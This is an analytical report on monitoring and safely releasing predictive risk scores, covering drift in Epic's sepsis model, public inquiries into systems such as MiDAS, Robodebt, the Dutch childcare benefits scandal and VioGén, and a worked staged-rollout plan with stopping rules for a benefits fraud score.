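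The strength of this reply depends on how urgently the score matters. The paper contrasts Epic's sepsis model with a Scottish score that estimates the risk of an emergency admission within a year. GPs receive the Scottish score monthly and weigh it alongside much other information, so a missing score is unlikely to do immediate harm. For the sepsis model, the paper calls withholding scores for a group of patients a "gross violation" of research ethics, because the patients are already very ill and a missed warning could kill them.

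That verdict assumes the sepsis score helps, which nobody had shown for the first Epic model. The same uncertainty justified hiding alerts on some wards in the SCREEN trial. Chislett and colleagues accept that it may exist when an organisation first introduces a score. An organisation that adopts a score without testing it therefore has the strongest case for withholding it from a group at launch, but should shrink or end that group if the score proves to save lives. As with silent trials, the objection is weaker for a fraud score, because withholding it spares some honest claimants from being wrongly flagged.

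### Drift in systems already in use

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues reported in 2021 that daily alerts from Epic's first sepsis model rose by 43% across 24 American hospitals as the COVID-19 pandemic began, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert therefore more than doubled. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020. The change was visible in alert counts within weeks, long before anyone could have measured the model's accuracy. But nobody could tell from the counts how many of the extra alerts were wrong, because many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill.

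Feng, Gossmann and colleagues tested a CUSUM chart based on outcomes by replaying past records from a San Francisco hospital through a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They had trained the model on patients from January 2018 to May 2019. The simulated monitoring began in mid-December 2019, with limits that allowed a 20% chance of a false alarm. The CUSUM started to climb in May 2020 and raised an alarm roughly half a year later, in late 2020. Possible causes, which the chart could not distinguish, were a change in how the hospital gave anti-nausea drugs, a different mix of surgical patients and the effects of COVID-19 itself.

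Retraining the model after every ten patients raised its AUC from 0.59 early in the pandemic to 0.63, and the chart showed no further shift in calibration. However, an AUC of 0.63 is still poor, and retraining used 40% of the cases, which left fewer for monitoring.

Other cases come from *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, which reviewed 18 studies. Rohren and colleagues (2025) found that false positives from an imaging tool varied with the scanner manufacturer. In a study by Cook and colleagues (2026), staff monitoring a tool found failures in how the system routed images to it. Schinkel and colleagues (2023) monitored a model while hiding its output from clinicians and found that its performance stayed stable. Drift is therefore a risk but not inevitable, and no published figure shows how common it is among scores in use.

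Dolin and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Muralidharan and colleagues that found a surveillance plan for only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA. The review was about gaps in reporting, so some manufacturers may have plans they did not publish. Those that did publish a plan may not have followed it. The figure also excludes the many hospital scores that don't count as devices.

Research on monitoring is thin. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, published in July 2026, found limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. Most of the evidence from live use came from rich countries, and radiology was over-represented. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 earlier reviews, which consistently recommended monitoring but gave little standard guidance on what result should trigger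 action. The two papers share three authors, including the lead author, so they are not independent. However, *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, by a different team, also describes the evidence on monitoring methods as sparse.

These findings could be consistent with the 2024 American hospital survey, even though 79% of hospitals using predictive models reported checking at least a few of them after launch. Hospitals rarely publish routine checks, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* did not search internal reports or regulators' files. But if the checks stay private, hospitals cannot learn from one another which charts gave useful warnings or what persuaded someone to retire a model.

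### Incident reports and people who were never flagged

Statistical monitoring can overlook problems that staff notice at once, such as an alert that appears on the wrong patient's screen. *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*, which compares AI monitoring with drug safety, warns that relying on automated accuracy tests understates people's role in failures. *Accelerating health system innovation* describes how Duke's Sepsis Watch team let users send written feedback through the tool. A committee of managers, doctors and nurses monitored how well the programme worked.

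Staff should also report near misses, in which someone catches an error before it does harm. A useful report records the score, the model version, and what the employee saw and did. Near misses are more common than injuries, so they can reveal a fault sooner.

National reporting covers much less. *From Bench to Bedside* says that American device makers must report serious injuries and malfunctions, and that draft FDA guidance from 2025 says they should also have a plan for monitoring performance. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined devices cleared up to July 2023 and found that 5.2% had reports of harm or other adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, or people may not recognise when these devices cause harm. At least some of the recalled devices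 had no adverse event on file.

Incident systems work best for errors that people notice. A nurse who answers a false alert can report it, and a claimant whose payment stops can complain. When a score wrongly stays low, there is no alert to report, and staff are likely to blame the illness when the patient gets worse. A sepsis alert's log would therefore include every false alert but none of the missed patients. A claimant who receives too little money and is never selected for review by the score may not even know that a score exists.

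*AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases*, the plan for a review of adverse event reports, predicted that reporting would be especially poor for indirect harms. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that complaints and reports of serious events are unlikely to be enough on their own for generative AI.

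To find people the score missed, an organisation has to start from bad outcomes and work back to the score. Each month, a hospital could list every patient who died of sepsis, went to intensive care with it or received antibiotics late, and check whether the alert had fired. A welfare office could do the same with underpayments and frauds discovered by other means. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* describes how Thomas and colleagues (2023) looked for missed cases in a live tool by having a consultant read cases a second time and by tracking patients who came back. Such searches find only the misses that eventually became obvious, so they can't give a sensitivity figure. But a cluster of misses in one ward or one group of patients is reason enough to investigate.

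## Inquiries into systems that failed in use

When an organisation's own monitoring misses a fault, the fullest account often comes years later from a court, an auditor or a parliamentary inquiry. Six cases have enough records to compare. Five concern money, and their main danger is a false accusation or a wrong debt. The sixth is a Spanish police score for domestic violence, which is most dangerous when it gives a low score to a woman whose partner later kills her. Two of the six systems followed fixed rules and did not calculate a risk, but the agencies that ran them skipped the same kinds of check as the others.

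### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a $47 million system called MiDAS to decide, without staff, whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The federal district court for eastern Michigan described how it worked in *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). MiDAS compared claims with employers' wage records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose records did not match. If the person did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same if a reply included certain multiple-choice answers, even when the claimant said the error was unintentional. The software could not assess intent, which distinguishes fraud from a mistake.

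Claimants then had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of up to four times the amount. One of them, Patti Jo Cahoo, owed $7,095 in benefits and a $28,380 penalty because she had not answered a questionnaire posted to her online account. Anyone who did not appeal within 30 days could lose tax refunds and part of their wages.

A consultancy, CSG, had advised the agency to have an examiner review each recommended decision, which the agency didn't do for all cases. But CSG had also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud, and had proposed averaging people's earnings when better information was missing. For example, someone might earn $650 a week for eight weeks, lose the job and claim benefits for the other five weeks of the quarter. The employer reports $5,200 for the quarter, which averages $400 a week over 13 weeks. The claimant, who truthfully reported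 no earnings for five weeks, appears to have hidden $2,000. Such averaging accounted for 72% of the reversals in one batch of cases that the agency later reviewed, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

Appeal judges noticed the faults in MiDAS more than 15 months before the agency stopped issuing automatic findings in August 2015. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* describes an April 2014 ruling that attributed a fraud finding against a landscaping worker to a "glitch". He had correctly reported quitting his job. Other rulings that year mentioned documents that claimants had sent in but MiDAS could not read. Some records also seem to have gone missing when the agency moved data from its old computer.

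Protesting a demand did not necessarily stop Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency from collecting the money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court recounts how Grant Bauserman contested a $19,910 demand on time in December 2014. The agency took his tax refund the following June and did not accept until September that he owed nothing.

Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the unemployment agency's final review, which covered 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed.

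| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer first, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Together, these figures imply about 44,000 reversals, or 70%. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) shows that the better-known error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some cases. Kohl's *Automated Stategraft* overstates the total by applying that rate to more than 60,000 findings. Most of the reversals involved people who had been overpaid but had not intended to deceive anyone. They owed a repayment but should not have faced a fraud penalty.

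The lower reversal rate, 44%, was for cases that involved investigators. That rate is still very high, and the agency had not chosen those cases at random. Staff often applied the same rules as the computer, so their involvement was a weak check.

Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on mismatches found by a computer, and cut the maximum penalty from 400% to 100%. In January 2024 a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

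### California's suspended claims

In December 2020, California's Employment Development Department (EDD) hired Pondera, a fraud detection business owned by Thomson Reuters, to use risk scores to screen nearly 10 million unemployment claims from earlier in the pandemic. EDD then stopped payments on 1.1 million claims without notice, and claimants had to verify their identity online to restart them. At least 600,000 of these claims were legitimate, according to *The 2022-23 Budget*, a report by the Legislative Analyst's Office, the state legislature's nonpartisan adviser. Johnson, in *California Admits Using High-Risk AI*, gives 600,000 as the number of people whose benefits were paused, but that is roughly the number whose benefits were paused wrongly.

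The positive predictive value was therefore at most 45%, and probably lower, because people who had already used up their benefits had little reason to verify an old claim, and others may have given up trying. Yet 600,000 is only 6% of 10 million. If most claims were honest, the screening left about 94% of honest claimants alone, and a vendor could truthfully have advertised that figure as its specificity.

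In September 2020 a team appointed by the governor reported that EDD staff were finding one fraudulent claim for every 500 they picked out for closer review. The team recommended that EDD justify any anti-fraud measure with evidence of its effectiveness and its effects on all claimants. Three months later EDD suspended the 1.1 million claims. An official later said the department had set its fraud filters "on the high end", according to the Santa Monica Daily Press. A silent run would have shown how many claims that threshold would stop. EDD could also have asked a random sample of flagged claimants to verify their identity before it suspended any claims.

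The California Employment Development Department (EDD) started using the tool in December 2020 and began gathering information to evaluate it in March 2021. EDD's *Fraud Tools Assessment* describes a plan to compare the tool's flags with final decisions, but the reported results do not include how many flags were wrong. The report credits the tool with preventing 703,378 fraudulent claims in 2020. That is hard to reconcile with the legislative analysts' figures, which imply that at most 500,000 of the suspended claims were fraudulent. EDD may have included claims that were not suspended. It may also have counted people who never replied, since the analysts say it treated unverified claims as fraudulent when it estimated fraud in the state's regular programme.

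California's Employment Development Department (EDD) and the vendor adjusted the screening software's rules in January 2022 to affect fewer legitimate claimants. A month later, the analysts advised lawmakers to reject the contracts for the software. EDD continued to use it, and California's 2026 list of high-risk systems includes fraud screening of unemployment claims.

### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

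The Dutch tax service used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefits for the risk that they were inaccurate. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* explains that nationality was one of the model's risk factors. The Dutch privacy regulator later found the service's use of nationality data unlawful and discriminatory. According to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020), in May 2018 the service still held records of dual nationality for 1.4 million people, which it should have deleted in 2014. Comparing how often the model wrongly flagged applicants of different nationalities would have exposed the problem with it, although the law prohibited using nationality as a risk factor in this way however accurate the scores were.

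Much of the harm came from what officials did after choosing a family to check. If parents could not prove a small part of their childcare costs, the service could demand the whole year's benefit back, often tens of thousands of euros. A more accurate score would not have changed that rule. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, so the score was only one way of coming under suspicion. Lighthouse Reports considers it unclear how large a role the model played.

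Parents who went to court usually lost. The Council of State, the highest administrative court, supported the tax service's strict reading of the law until October 2019. Dutch News' *Highest Dutch court accused of 'discrimination' after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the head of the privacy regulator called those rulings a further wrong. A lawyer inside the tax service had warned in March 2017 that it was treating parents improperly, and the national ombudsman publicly criticised the service that August.

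A parliamentary inquiry reported in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. According to a news article in the AI Incident Database, the inquiry found that authorities had hidden information or misled parliament. In 2022 parliament called for a human rights assessment before officials use algorithms to make decisions about people.

By the end of 2025 the government had assessed more than 69,000 applications for compensation, according to Staten-Generaal records. Recognised victims received at least €30,000 each and €40,400 on average, or over €1.7 billion in total (Eerste Kamer, 2026). Dividing the total by the average gives about 42,000 parents. This is only a rough count of the people harmed by the tax service, and an even rougher guide to the harm caused by the risk score. In July 2026 the finance ministry was answering questions about whether some parents had received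 too much (Dutch Ministry of Finance, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026).

### Rotterdam's unused fairness test

Rotterdam began scoring its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients in 2017, with help from the consultancy Accenture. The model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. On average, the city investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people a year, sometimes with home visits.

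The developers had written a program to check whether the top tenth of scores contained too many people of one gender, age group, district or relationship status, but the city confirmed to Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used it. The model's overall accuracy should also have worried managers, because the city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than picking people at random. For example, if random investigations found a problem in 20% of cases, investigations chosen by the model would find problems in 30%, and the other 70% of people investigated would have done nothing wrong.

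The journalists obtained the model and ran the missing test. They made two copies of the training data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Women, young people, parents and people with poor Dutch received higher scores. The researchers had no data on accuracy for each group, so they could not tell how many of the extra flags were wrong. The training data also did not represent all welfare recipients.

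Rotterdam's court of audit warned in 2021 that using fluency in Dutch to calculate the city's risk scores could lead to discrimination. The city put the model on hold in the middle of that year, saying that internal assessments had found bias it could not remove. By then it had used the scores for about four years, and it is not known how many people it wrongly investigated. Amsterdam, which did test its model for bias before a pilot, ended the pilot within months.

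### Robodebt, a rule without a score

Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated welfare debts by averaging income, without predicting anything. From 2016 it divided a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records evenly among 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. If the average was higher, the person had to prove the calculation wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old, or face a debt. Michigan used the same kind of averaging, but Robodebt applied it to a whole year.

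A hospital needs hundreds of cases to judge a learned score such as a sepsis model, because a model that misses one patient may still be useful. But one casual worker with uneven earnings is enough to show that averaging can create a debt that does not exist. The department could also have checked a few hundred debts against payslips to see how often this happened. Even if those debts had proved accurate, the scheme would still have been unlawful, because the law required officials to use what people had actually earned in each fortnight.

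Government lawyers had raised this problem in 2014, before the scheme began. A tribunal member ruled against the method in March 2017. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other recipients were unlikely to learn of the ruling. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before it conceded a test case in court. According to the court judgment that approved a class action settlement in 2021, the government had unlawfully claimed debts from about 433,000 people under the scheme.

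Australia's Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 with 57 recommendations. It recommended that the government consider creating a body to audit automated decisions, and that it make the rules behind such systems available to independent experts. It also recommended a process for identifying tribunal decisions that raise significant legal problems.

### VioGén and the danger of a low score

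VioGén, which Spain's interior ministry launched in 2007, estimates the risk that a woman who has reported a violent partner will suffer further violence. A police officer fills in a questionnaire, and the software assigns a risk level that helps determine how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level, but they accept the software's result about 95% of the time, according to a 2022 audit by Eticas, a Spanish group that examines algorithms. Eticas had no access to the system's data and relied on public figures and interviews with women, so it couldn't measure sensitivity.

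The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that partners or former partners had killed at least 247 women after a VioGén assessment. In a judicial review of 98 killings, 55 of the women had received one of the two lowest risk levels. This is a serious warning, but it does not prove that the score is worse than police judgement. If, for example, 85% of all women assessed were at those two levels, women at the higher levels would be about 4.4 times as likely to be killed. The score would then help to identify women at greater risk, even though more than half of those killed had been rated at the two lowest levels. Protection may also have prevented some killings at the higher levels, which would make the score look less accurate than it is.

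Killings are so rare that no threshold can solve the problem alone. The 247 deaths amount to roughly 15 a year, and the system had about 92,000 active cases in 2024. A score with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% would flag about 9,000 women, including 12 of the 15 who would be killed. Police could not guard that many women around the clock. The other three would die without being flagged, so a low score is never a good reason to offer a woman no protection.

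The ministry has revised VioGén several times. A 2019 version added a separate scale for the risk of homicide, because the signs that a partner will kill differ from the signs of repeated violence. VioGén 2, which followed in January 2025, removed the lowest risk level, so the software can no longer rate a case as having no appreciable risk. But a woman who moves from the old bottom level to "low" is safer only if the police do more for her. Comparing repeat attacks and deaths at each level before and after the change would begin to show whether the revision protects women better, though the ministry would have to adjust for changes in who reports violence.

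### What the failures have in common

| System | Early documented warning | What happened later | Scale of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | April 2014, appeal ruling | Automatic findings ended August 2015 | About 44,000 findings reversed |
| California's screening | September 2020, before launch | Adjusted January 2022, still in use | At least 600,000 legitimate claims stopped |
| Dutch childcare benefits | March 2017, internal lawyer | Court changed course October 2019 | About 42,000 parents compensated |
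| Rotterdam's score | 2021, court of audit | Put on hold mid-2021 | Unknown |
| Robodebt | 2014, before launch | Averaging alone ended November 2019 | About 433,000 people |
| VioGén | No clear first date | Revised 2019 and 2025, still in use | 247 deaths after an assessment, share due to the score unknown |

In Michigan, California, Australia and the Dutch benefits system, people under suspicion had to prove their innocence. This was unfair to people who had moved house or thrown away old payslips, and it introduced errors into the agencies' records, much as reviewers' mistaken refusals do. If 300 of 1,000 flagged people have committed fraud and half of the 700 honest ones don't reply, an agency that treats silence as guilt will record 650 frauds, more than twice the true number.

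Some agencies had a financial reason not to examine their systems too closely. Michigan's agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and Carr notes that state auditors had criticised it for failing to collect fraud penalties. Within about a year of the launch of MiDAS, the agency's penalty and interest fund had grown from $3 million to more than $69 million, according to Kohl. Officials could have taken this growth as evidence of success. The Australian government had counted on more than A$1 billion in savings from Robodebt, so stopping it would have created a budget shortfall. Savings can't explain every case, though. California's screening responded to a real surge of fraud in a federal programme, and VioGén had no savings target.

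Warnings also reached people who could not act on them. A Michigan judge could cancel one fraud finding but could not switch off the system. CSG could only advise. Kohl quotes the vendor as saying that officials suggested turning the system off only once it had become a big enough issue in the newspapers. In Australia, lawyers advised a department that went ahead anyway. Each of these organisations had someone with the legal power to stop its system, but nobody was specifically responsible for collecting the warnings and deciding whether to use that power.

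### Appeals as an error signal

Michigan could have found the fault within months by looking at appeals. Judges upheld only 8% of the state unemployment agency's fraud findings, compared with 21% of its other decisions, according to an audit described in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92% included cases that judges modified or sent back, so not all of those claimants had won. By April 2015 the backlog of appeals had passed 26,000.

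A simple rule could have turned these results into an alarm. Suppose an agency expects judges to uphold 60% of its findings, and decides to suspend automatic findings if judges uphold five or fewer in any batch of 20. If the true rate is still 60%, only about one batch in 600 will trigger a suspension. If the rate has fallen to 8%, more than 99% of batches will. Appeals resolved 4,955 of Michigan's fraud findings from the 22 months of automatic decisions, or about 225 for each month of decisions, so the agency would not have needed to wait long for a batch of 20 once judges began to rule.

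Appeals are much better for detecting a problem than for measuring the error rate. Those 4,955 cases were about 7% of the total, and the people who appealed may have had stronger grounds than those who did not. Many others never knew they had anything to appeal. Michigan Public (2016) reports that state auditors found many people had received no notice of the accusation. A fall in appeals could mean that the system has improved or that notices are going to the wrong addresses. An agency can tell which by reviewing a random sample of flagged cases that nobody appealed. Michigan's later review examined such cases on a much larger scale.

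A low success rate on appeal can be just as misleading. Dutch parents kept losing because the court accepted the rule that was harming them, so counting successful appeals would not have revealed the problem. Lawyers and complaints staff also need to read some of the cases that claimants lose. A woman whom VioGén rates as low risk has no accusation or debt to appeal against, so police have to look for errors by reviewing repeat attacks.

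California's Legislative Analyst's Office found that more than half of the Employment Development Department's benefit denials that claimants appeal are overturned, and recommended that the department audit its denials to learn why. This figure covers denials of all kinds, so it is not an error rate for the fraud score.

### Why the cases give no failure rate

Inquiries investigate failures, so these six cases can't show how often systems of this kind fail. They also can't prove that the features they share caused the harm. Imagine 200 fraud systems, of which 160 make claimants prove their innocence. If 5% of systems fail whether or not they have this feature, eight of the 160 will fail, along with two of the other 40. Someone who read only the ten inquiry reports would find the feature in 80% of them and might wrongly conclude that it caused the failures. To test whether a shared feature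 causes failures, researchers would also need to study systems that did not fail.

The case for changing the burden of proof rests on how the failure happened. Court records show, step by step, how an unanswered questionnaire became a fraud finding in Michigan. Even without a comparison group, it is clear that a different rule would have prevented that finding. The records are weaker evidence of motives, such as whether officials ignored warnings because of the money.

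Some kinds of failure are also more likely to lead to an inquiry. A failure that costs hundreds of thousands of people money at once can attract journalists and lawyers, while a hospital score that misses one extra patient a month probably won't. Private companies face fewer public records requests than government agencies. The Dutch privacy regulator warned in its annual report for 2023 that "very little has changed" since the childcare scandal, according to Dutch News' *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data* (2024). The regulator sees more of these systems than most people do, but its statement is a judgement rather than a count of failures.

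## A release plan when there is little time to test

California's unemployment agency suspended 1.1 million claims three months after state advisers had asked for evidence that such measures worked. An organisation under that kind of pressure rarely has time for a full trial, but it can still decide how far to rely on a score while it gathers evidence. Researchers and regulators have published many plans for releasing such systems in stages.

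### What the published plans recommend

*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (2026), a scoping review, found 46 frameworks. Of the 44 it could assess for purpose and performance measures, 39 (about 88%) were for research, such as checklists for writing up a study, and only four were meant to guide real use. About a quarter covered human oversight. These percentages are rough, because the 46 include a manual on writing chatbot prompts and a simulation study of sample sizes. Even so, a hospital searching for a release plan will mostly find advice on how to report research.

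Plans that cover release often borrow the phases of drug trials. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) was an early example, and *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes a 2025 version by Jacqueline You and colleagues. Phase 1 tests safety on past records or in a silent trial. Phase 2 tests efficacy on live data, usually still in the background. Phase 3 compares the tool with standard care at several sites, and phase 4 is monitoring. The analogy is loose in phase 2 because a phase 2 drug trial gives patients the drug, whereas a score running in the background changes nobody's care and so can't show efficacy in the same sense.

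*Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026) proposes five phases: a test on past records, a feasibility test, a pilot at one centre, a randomised trial at several, and monitoring. Low-risk models that outsiders have already validated may skip the pilot and the trial. The plan is unusually specific about what happens when monitoring finds a problem. In its example, a sepsis model becomes poorly calibrated for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital switches off alerts for that group, finds the cause, recalibrates the model, runs the new version silently for seven days and restores the alerts. Seven days is long enough to show that the software runs but too short to confirm the calibration, since a hospital with 33 sepsis cases a month would see about eight in a week, at all ages.

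Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025), in *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, reject freezing a model before release. Under "dynamic deployment", the model keeps learning from new data and from its users while the hospital monitors the whole system, including staff. The researchers propose this for language models, and accept that tasks with a predictable structure have less to gain and that continual learning may be too risky in some high-risk uses. Both reservations apply to a fraud score. If it learned continuously from reviewers' refusals, it would also learn their mistakes, and last month's test results would describe an earlier version of the model.

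The US device regulator, the FDA, takes a position in between. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) lets a manufacturer seek approval for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer's plan has three parts: a list of the planned changes, an explanation of how it will make and test each one, and an assessment of the risks. The manufacturer sets the pass mark beforehand. If a new version fails for reasons the manufacturer can't resolve, it must record the failure and drop the change. It also compares each new version with both the original and the previous version. Otherwise, ten updates could each pass while losing one percentage point of sensitivity, for a total loss of ten points. The current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for the same three parts.

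| Proposal | Comparison with ordinary practice | How the model may change |
|---|---|---|
| You and colleagues | In phase 3 | Recalibration when monitoring shows a need |
| Fosset and colleagues | Randomised trial for new or high-risk models | In separate versions, within limits set beforehand |
| Rosenthal and colleagues | Possible but optional | Continuously |
| FDA change plans | None for updates, which are compared with earlier versions | Only in the approved ways |

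All four call for someone to keep checking after release. An earlier review of 25 articles, *Frameworks for procurement, integration, monitoring, and evaluation of artificial intelligence tools*, found similar agreement, including on choosing performance measures in advance. The main disagreements are over whether a tool needs a controlled trial and whether it may change between tests.

### Whether anyone has tested the plans

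Only two of the 46 frameworks in the scoping review had any empirical validation, and that was of how well they work as measuring tools. One is a scoring system for AI studies, whose developers checked whether different raters gave the same study similar marks. That check is useful, but it does not measure harm to patients. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* offers its own guide to what each kind of study can support and warns readers not to treat it as validated. Nobody appears to have compared organisations that followed a staged plan with those that did not. There is better evidence for individual steps such as silent trials, one of which showed that a kidney model was flagging every scan.

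*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports that 28 of the 168 AI devices authorised in 2024 (16.7%) had change plans. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe how one such plan worked in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. IMVARIA updated Fibresolve, which helps doctors diagnose a scarring lung disease from CT scans, and ran both versions on the same 300 patients. Sensitivity was 44.6% for the new version and 41.0% for the old one. The plan allowed a loss of up to ten percentage points, and the confidence interval for the difference, from −1.2 to +9.1, was well within that limit.

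The procedure worked as intended, but the limit was loose. A new version could have lost almost a quarter of the old version's sensitivity and still passed. The vendor also ran the test itself, using past patients, so it did not measure how doctors use the new version. Change plans cover only medical devices, which leaves out fraud scores and many hospital scores.

### Eight weeks and 2,000 applications

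Suppose a benefits agency with five offices must start using a vendor's fraud score in eight weeks. It receives 500 applications a week, and 5% of them are wrong, although the agency doesn't know this rate yet. The score flags 10% of all applications.

| Weeks | Work |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | Write the hazard list, the minimum results for a launch and the stopping rules |
| 1–4 | Score every application silently, using one frozen version |
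| 3–6 | Investigate all flagged applications and a random sample of the others |
| 7 | Train staff and rehearse switching the score off |
| 8 | Start in one office, or keep the score silent if it missed the minimum |

The agency writes its rules in the first two weeks because nobody has seen a result by then. Under the last row, managers can also meet the deadline even if the score performs poorly, since they can keep running it silently.

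After four weeks the agency has scored 2,000 applications. It investigates all 200 flagged ones and finds 60 wrong. It audits 300 of the 1,800 unflagged ones and finds 7 wrong. If each investigation takes three hours, the 500 investigations take ten reviewers four weeks.

Seven misses in 300 is a rate of 2.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.94% to 4.75%. Applying the two ends of that interval to all 1,800 unflagged applications gives a range for sensitivity.

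| Miss rate | Wrong applications missed | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.94% (low end) | 17 | 60 ÷ 77 = 78% |
| 2.3% (as found) | 42 | 60 ÷ 102 = 59% |
| 4.75% (high end) | 85 | 60 ÷ 145 = 41% |

The score may catch four in five wrong applications or only two in five.

### What use the results justify

Seven of every ten people flagged have done nothing wrong. If a flag stopped payment, the agency would delay payments to about 35 honest applicants a week. Staff also cannot clear an application just because its score is low, since between 22% and 59% of the wrong applications have low scores.

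The score does help reviewers find wrong applications. About 5% of all applications are wrong, compared with 30% of flagged ones, a gap too large to be due to chance. The agency can therefore use the score as advice on which files to read first and still send every payment on its usual date. A wrong flag then takes up three hours of a reviewer's time and usually does the applicant no harm.

*Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of software that labels anatomy during gallbladder surgery, recommends stronger evidence the closer an output comes to an irreversible action. The benefits agency has only weak evidence for its score, so it can apply the same principle by not using the score for any action that it can't easily undo.

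A limit like this makes up for missing evidence only while staff follow it, and a manager with a backlog may be tempted to hold flagged payments until someone has looked at them. The simplest protection is never to send the score to the payment system. If the agency later wants to stop payments for the very highest scores, it needs separate evidence for that use. Even if 29 such flags in a row all proved right, the agency could conclude with 95% confidence only that more than 90% of such flags are right.

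### Step sizes and stopping rules

The score starts in one office, chosen by lot, while the other four keep the old process and provide a comparison.

| Step | Offices | Flags a week | Length | Condition for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | 10 | 13 weeks | The office finds more errors per reviewer hour than the other four |
| 2 | Two | 20 | 13 weeks | The same, and sensitivity is unlikely to be below 45% |
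| 3 | Five | 50 | Until the end of the first year | Permission to use the score lapses unless the agency renews it |

The score keeps running silently in the offices that don't yet use it, so the agency can audit 30 unflagged applications a week from across all five offices. It mixes these into the queue of flagged files without marking them. If the miss rate and the accuracy of the flags stay the same, the range for sensitivity would narrow to about 47% to 71% after step 1, and to about 52% to 67% after a year.

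The stopping rules need numbers, because almost any disappointing result has an innocent explanation once a project is under way.

| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| Six or fewer correct flags in a block of 40 | Pause and look for the cause |
| Fewer than 30 or more than 70 flags in a week across all five offices | Pause and check the data feed |
| A flag stops or delays even one payment | Pause the same day |
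| Honest applicants in one group receive flags at over twice another group's rate for 13 weeks | Pause and review the inputs |
| Flagged files wait more than two weeks for a reader | Add no more offices |

The first rule illustrates how to choose a threshold. About one block in 42 will trigger a pause by chance if 30% of flags are still correct, compared with nine in ten if the share has fallen to 10%. A block takes four weeks in one office, so the agency may also want a monitoring chart, which can detect a smaller decline. The rule on groups is less sensitive because the first office will produce only about 90 wrong flags in 13 weeks. That is enough to detect a twofold gap between two large groups, but not a gap of 30%.

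### Switching the score off

Fosset and colleagues want a team with five roles to oversee each model: a clinician, a data scientist, a statistician, a specialist in regulation and a patient or community representative. A benefits agency could copy most of this, with a caseworker in place of the clinician. But a team that meets weekly is too slow to stop a fault, so one named manager, with a named deputy, should be able to switch the score off without asking anyone. The agencies that faced inquiries had made nobody specifically responsible for this. The whole team should have to agree before the score is switched back on, and the manager's bonus or targets should not depend on the project.

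In week 7 the manager rehearses the shutdown by turning off the score without notice during a working day. The team checks that new applications reach the old queue, that no files are lost in the switch and that reviewers still know what to do. They also time the return to the old process, because the agency should know before launch if it takes three days. The old process must stay staffed, which is easy while four offices still use it but harder in step 3.

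Lonkar (2026) states in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* that restoring an earlier version of an AI agent that changes its own settings can't reverse what the agent has already done in the outside world. Rolling back a risk score likewise can't reverse a wrongly refused claim. The agency therefore needs a list of every decision in which a flag played a part, so that reviewers can reopen those decisions after a fault.

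### Vendor updates and the contract

A vendor that runs the score on its own servers can change it without the agency noticing. Zhou (2026) describes this problem for products built on language models in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*. A provider's new version of the model can change how a product behaves even when nobody has changed the product's own code.

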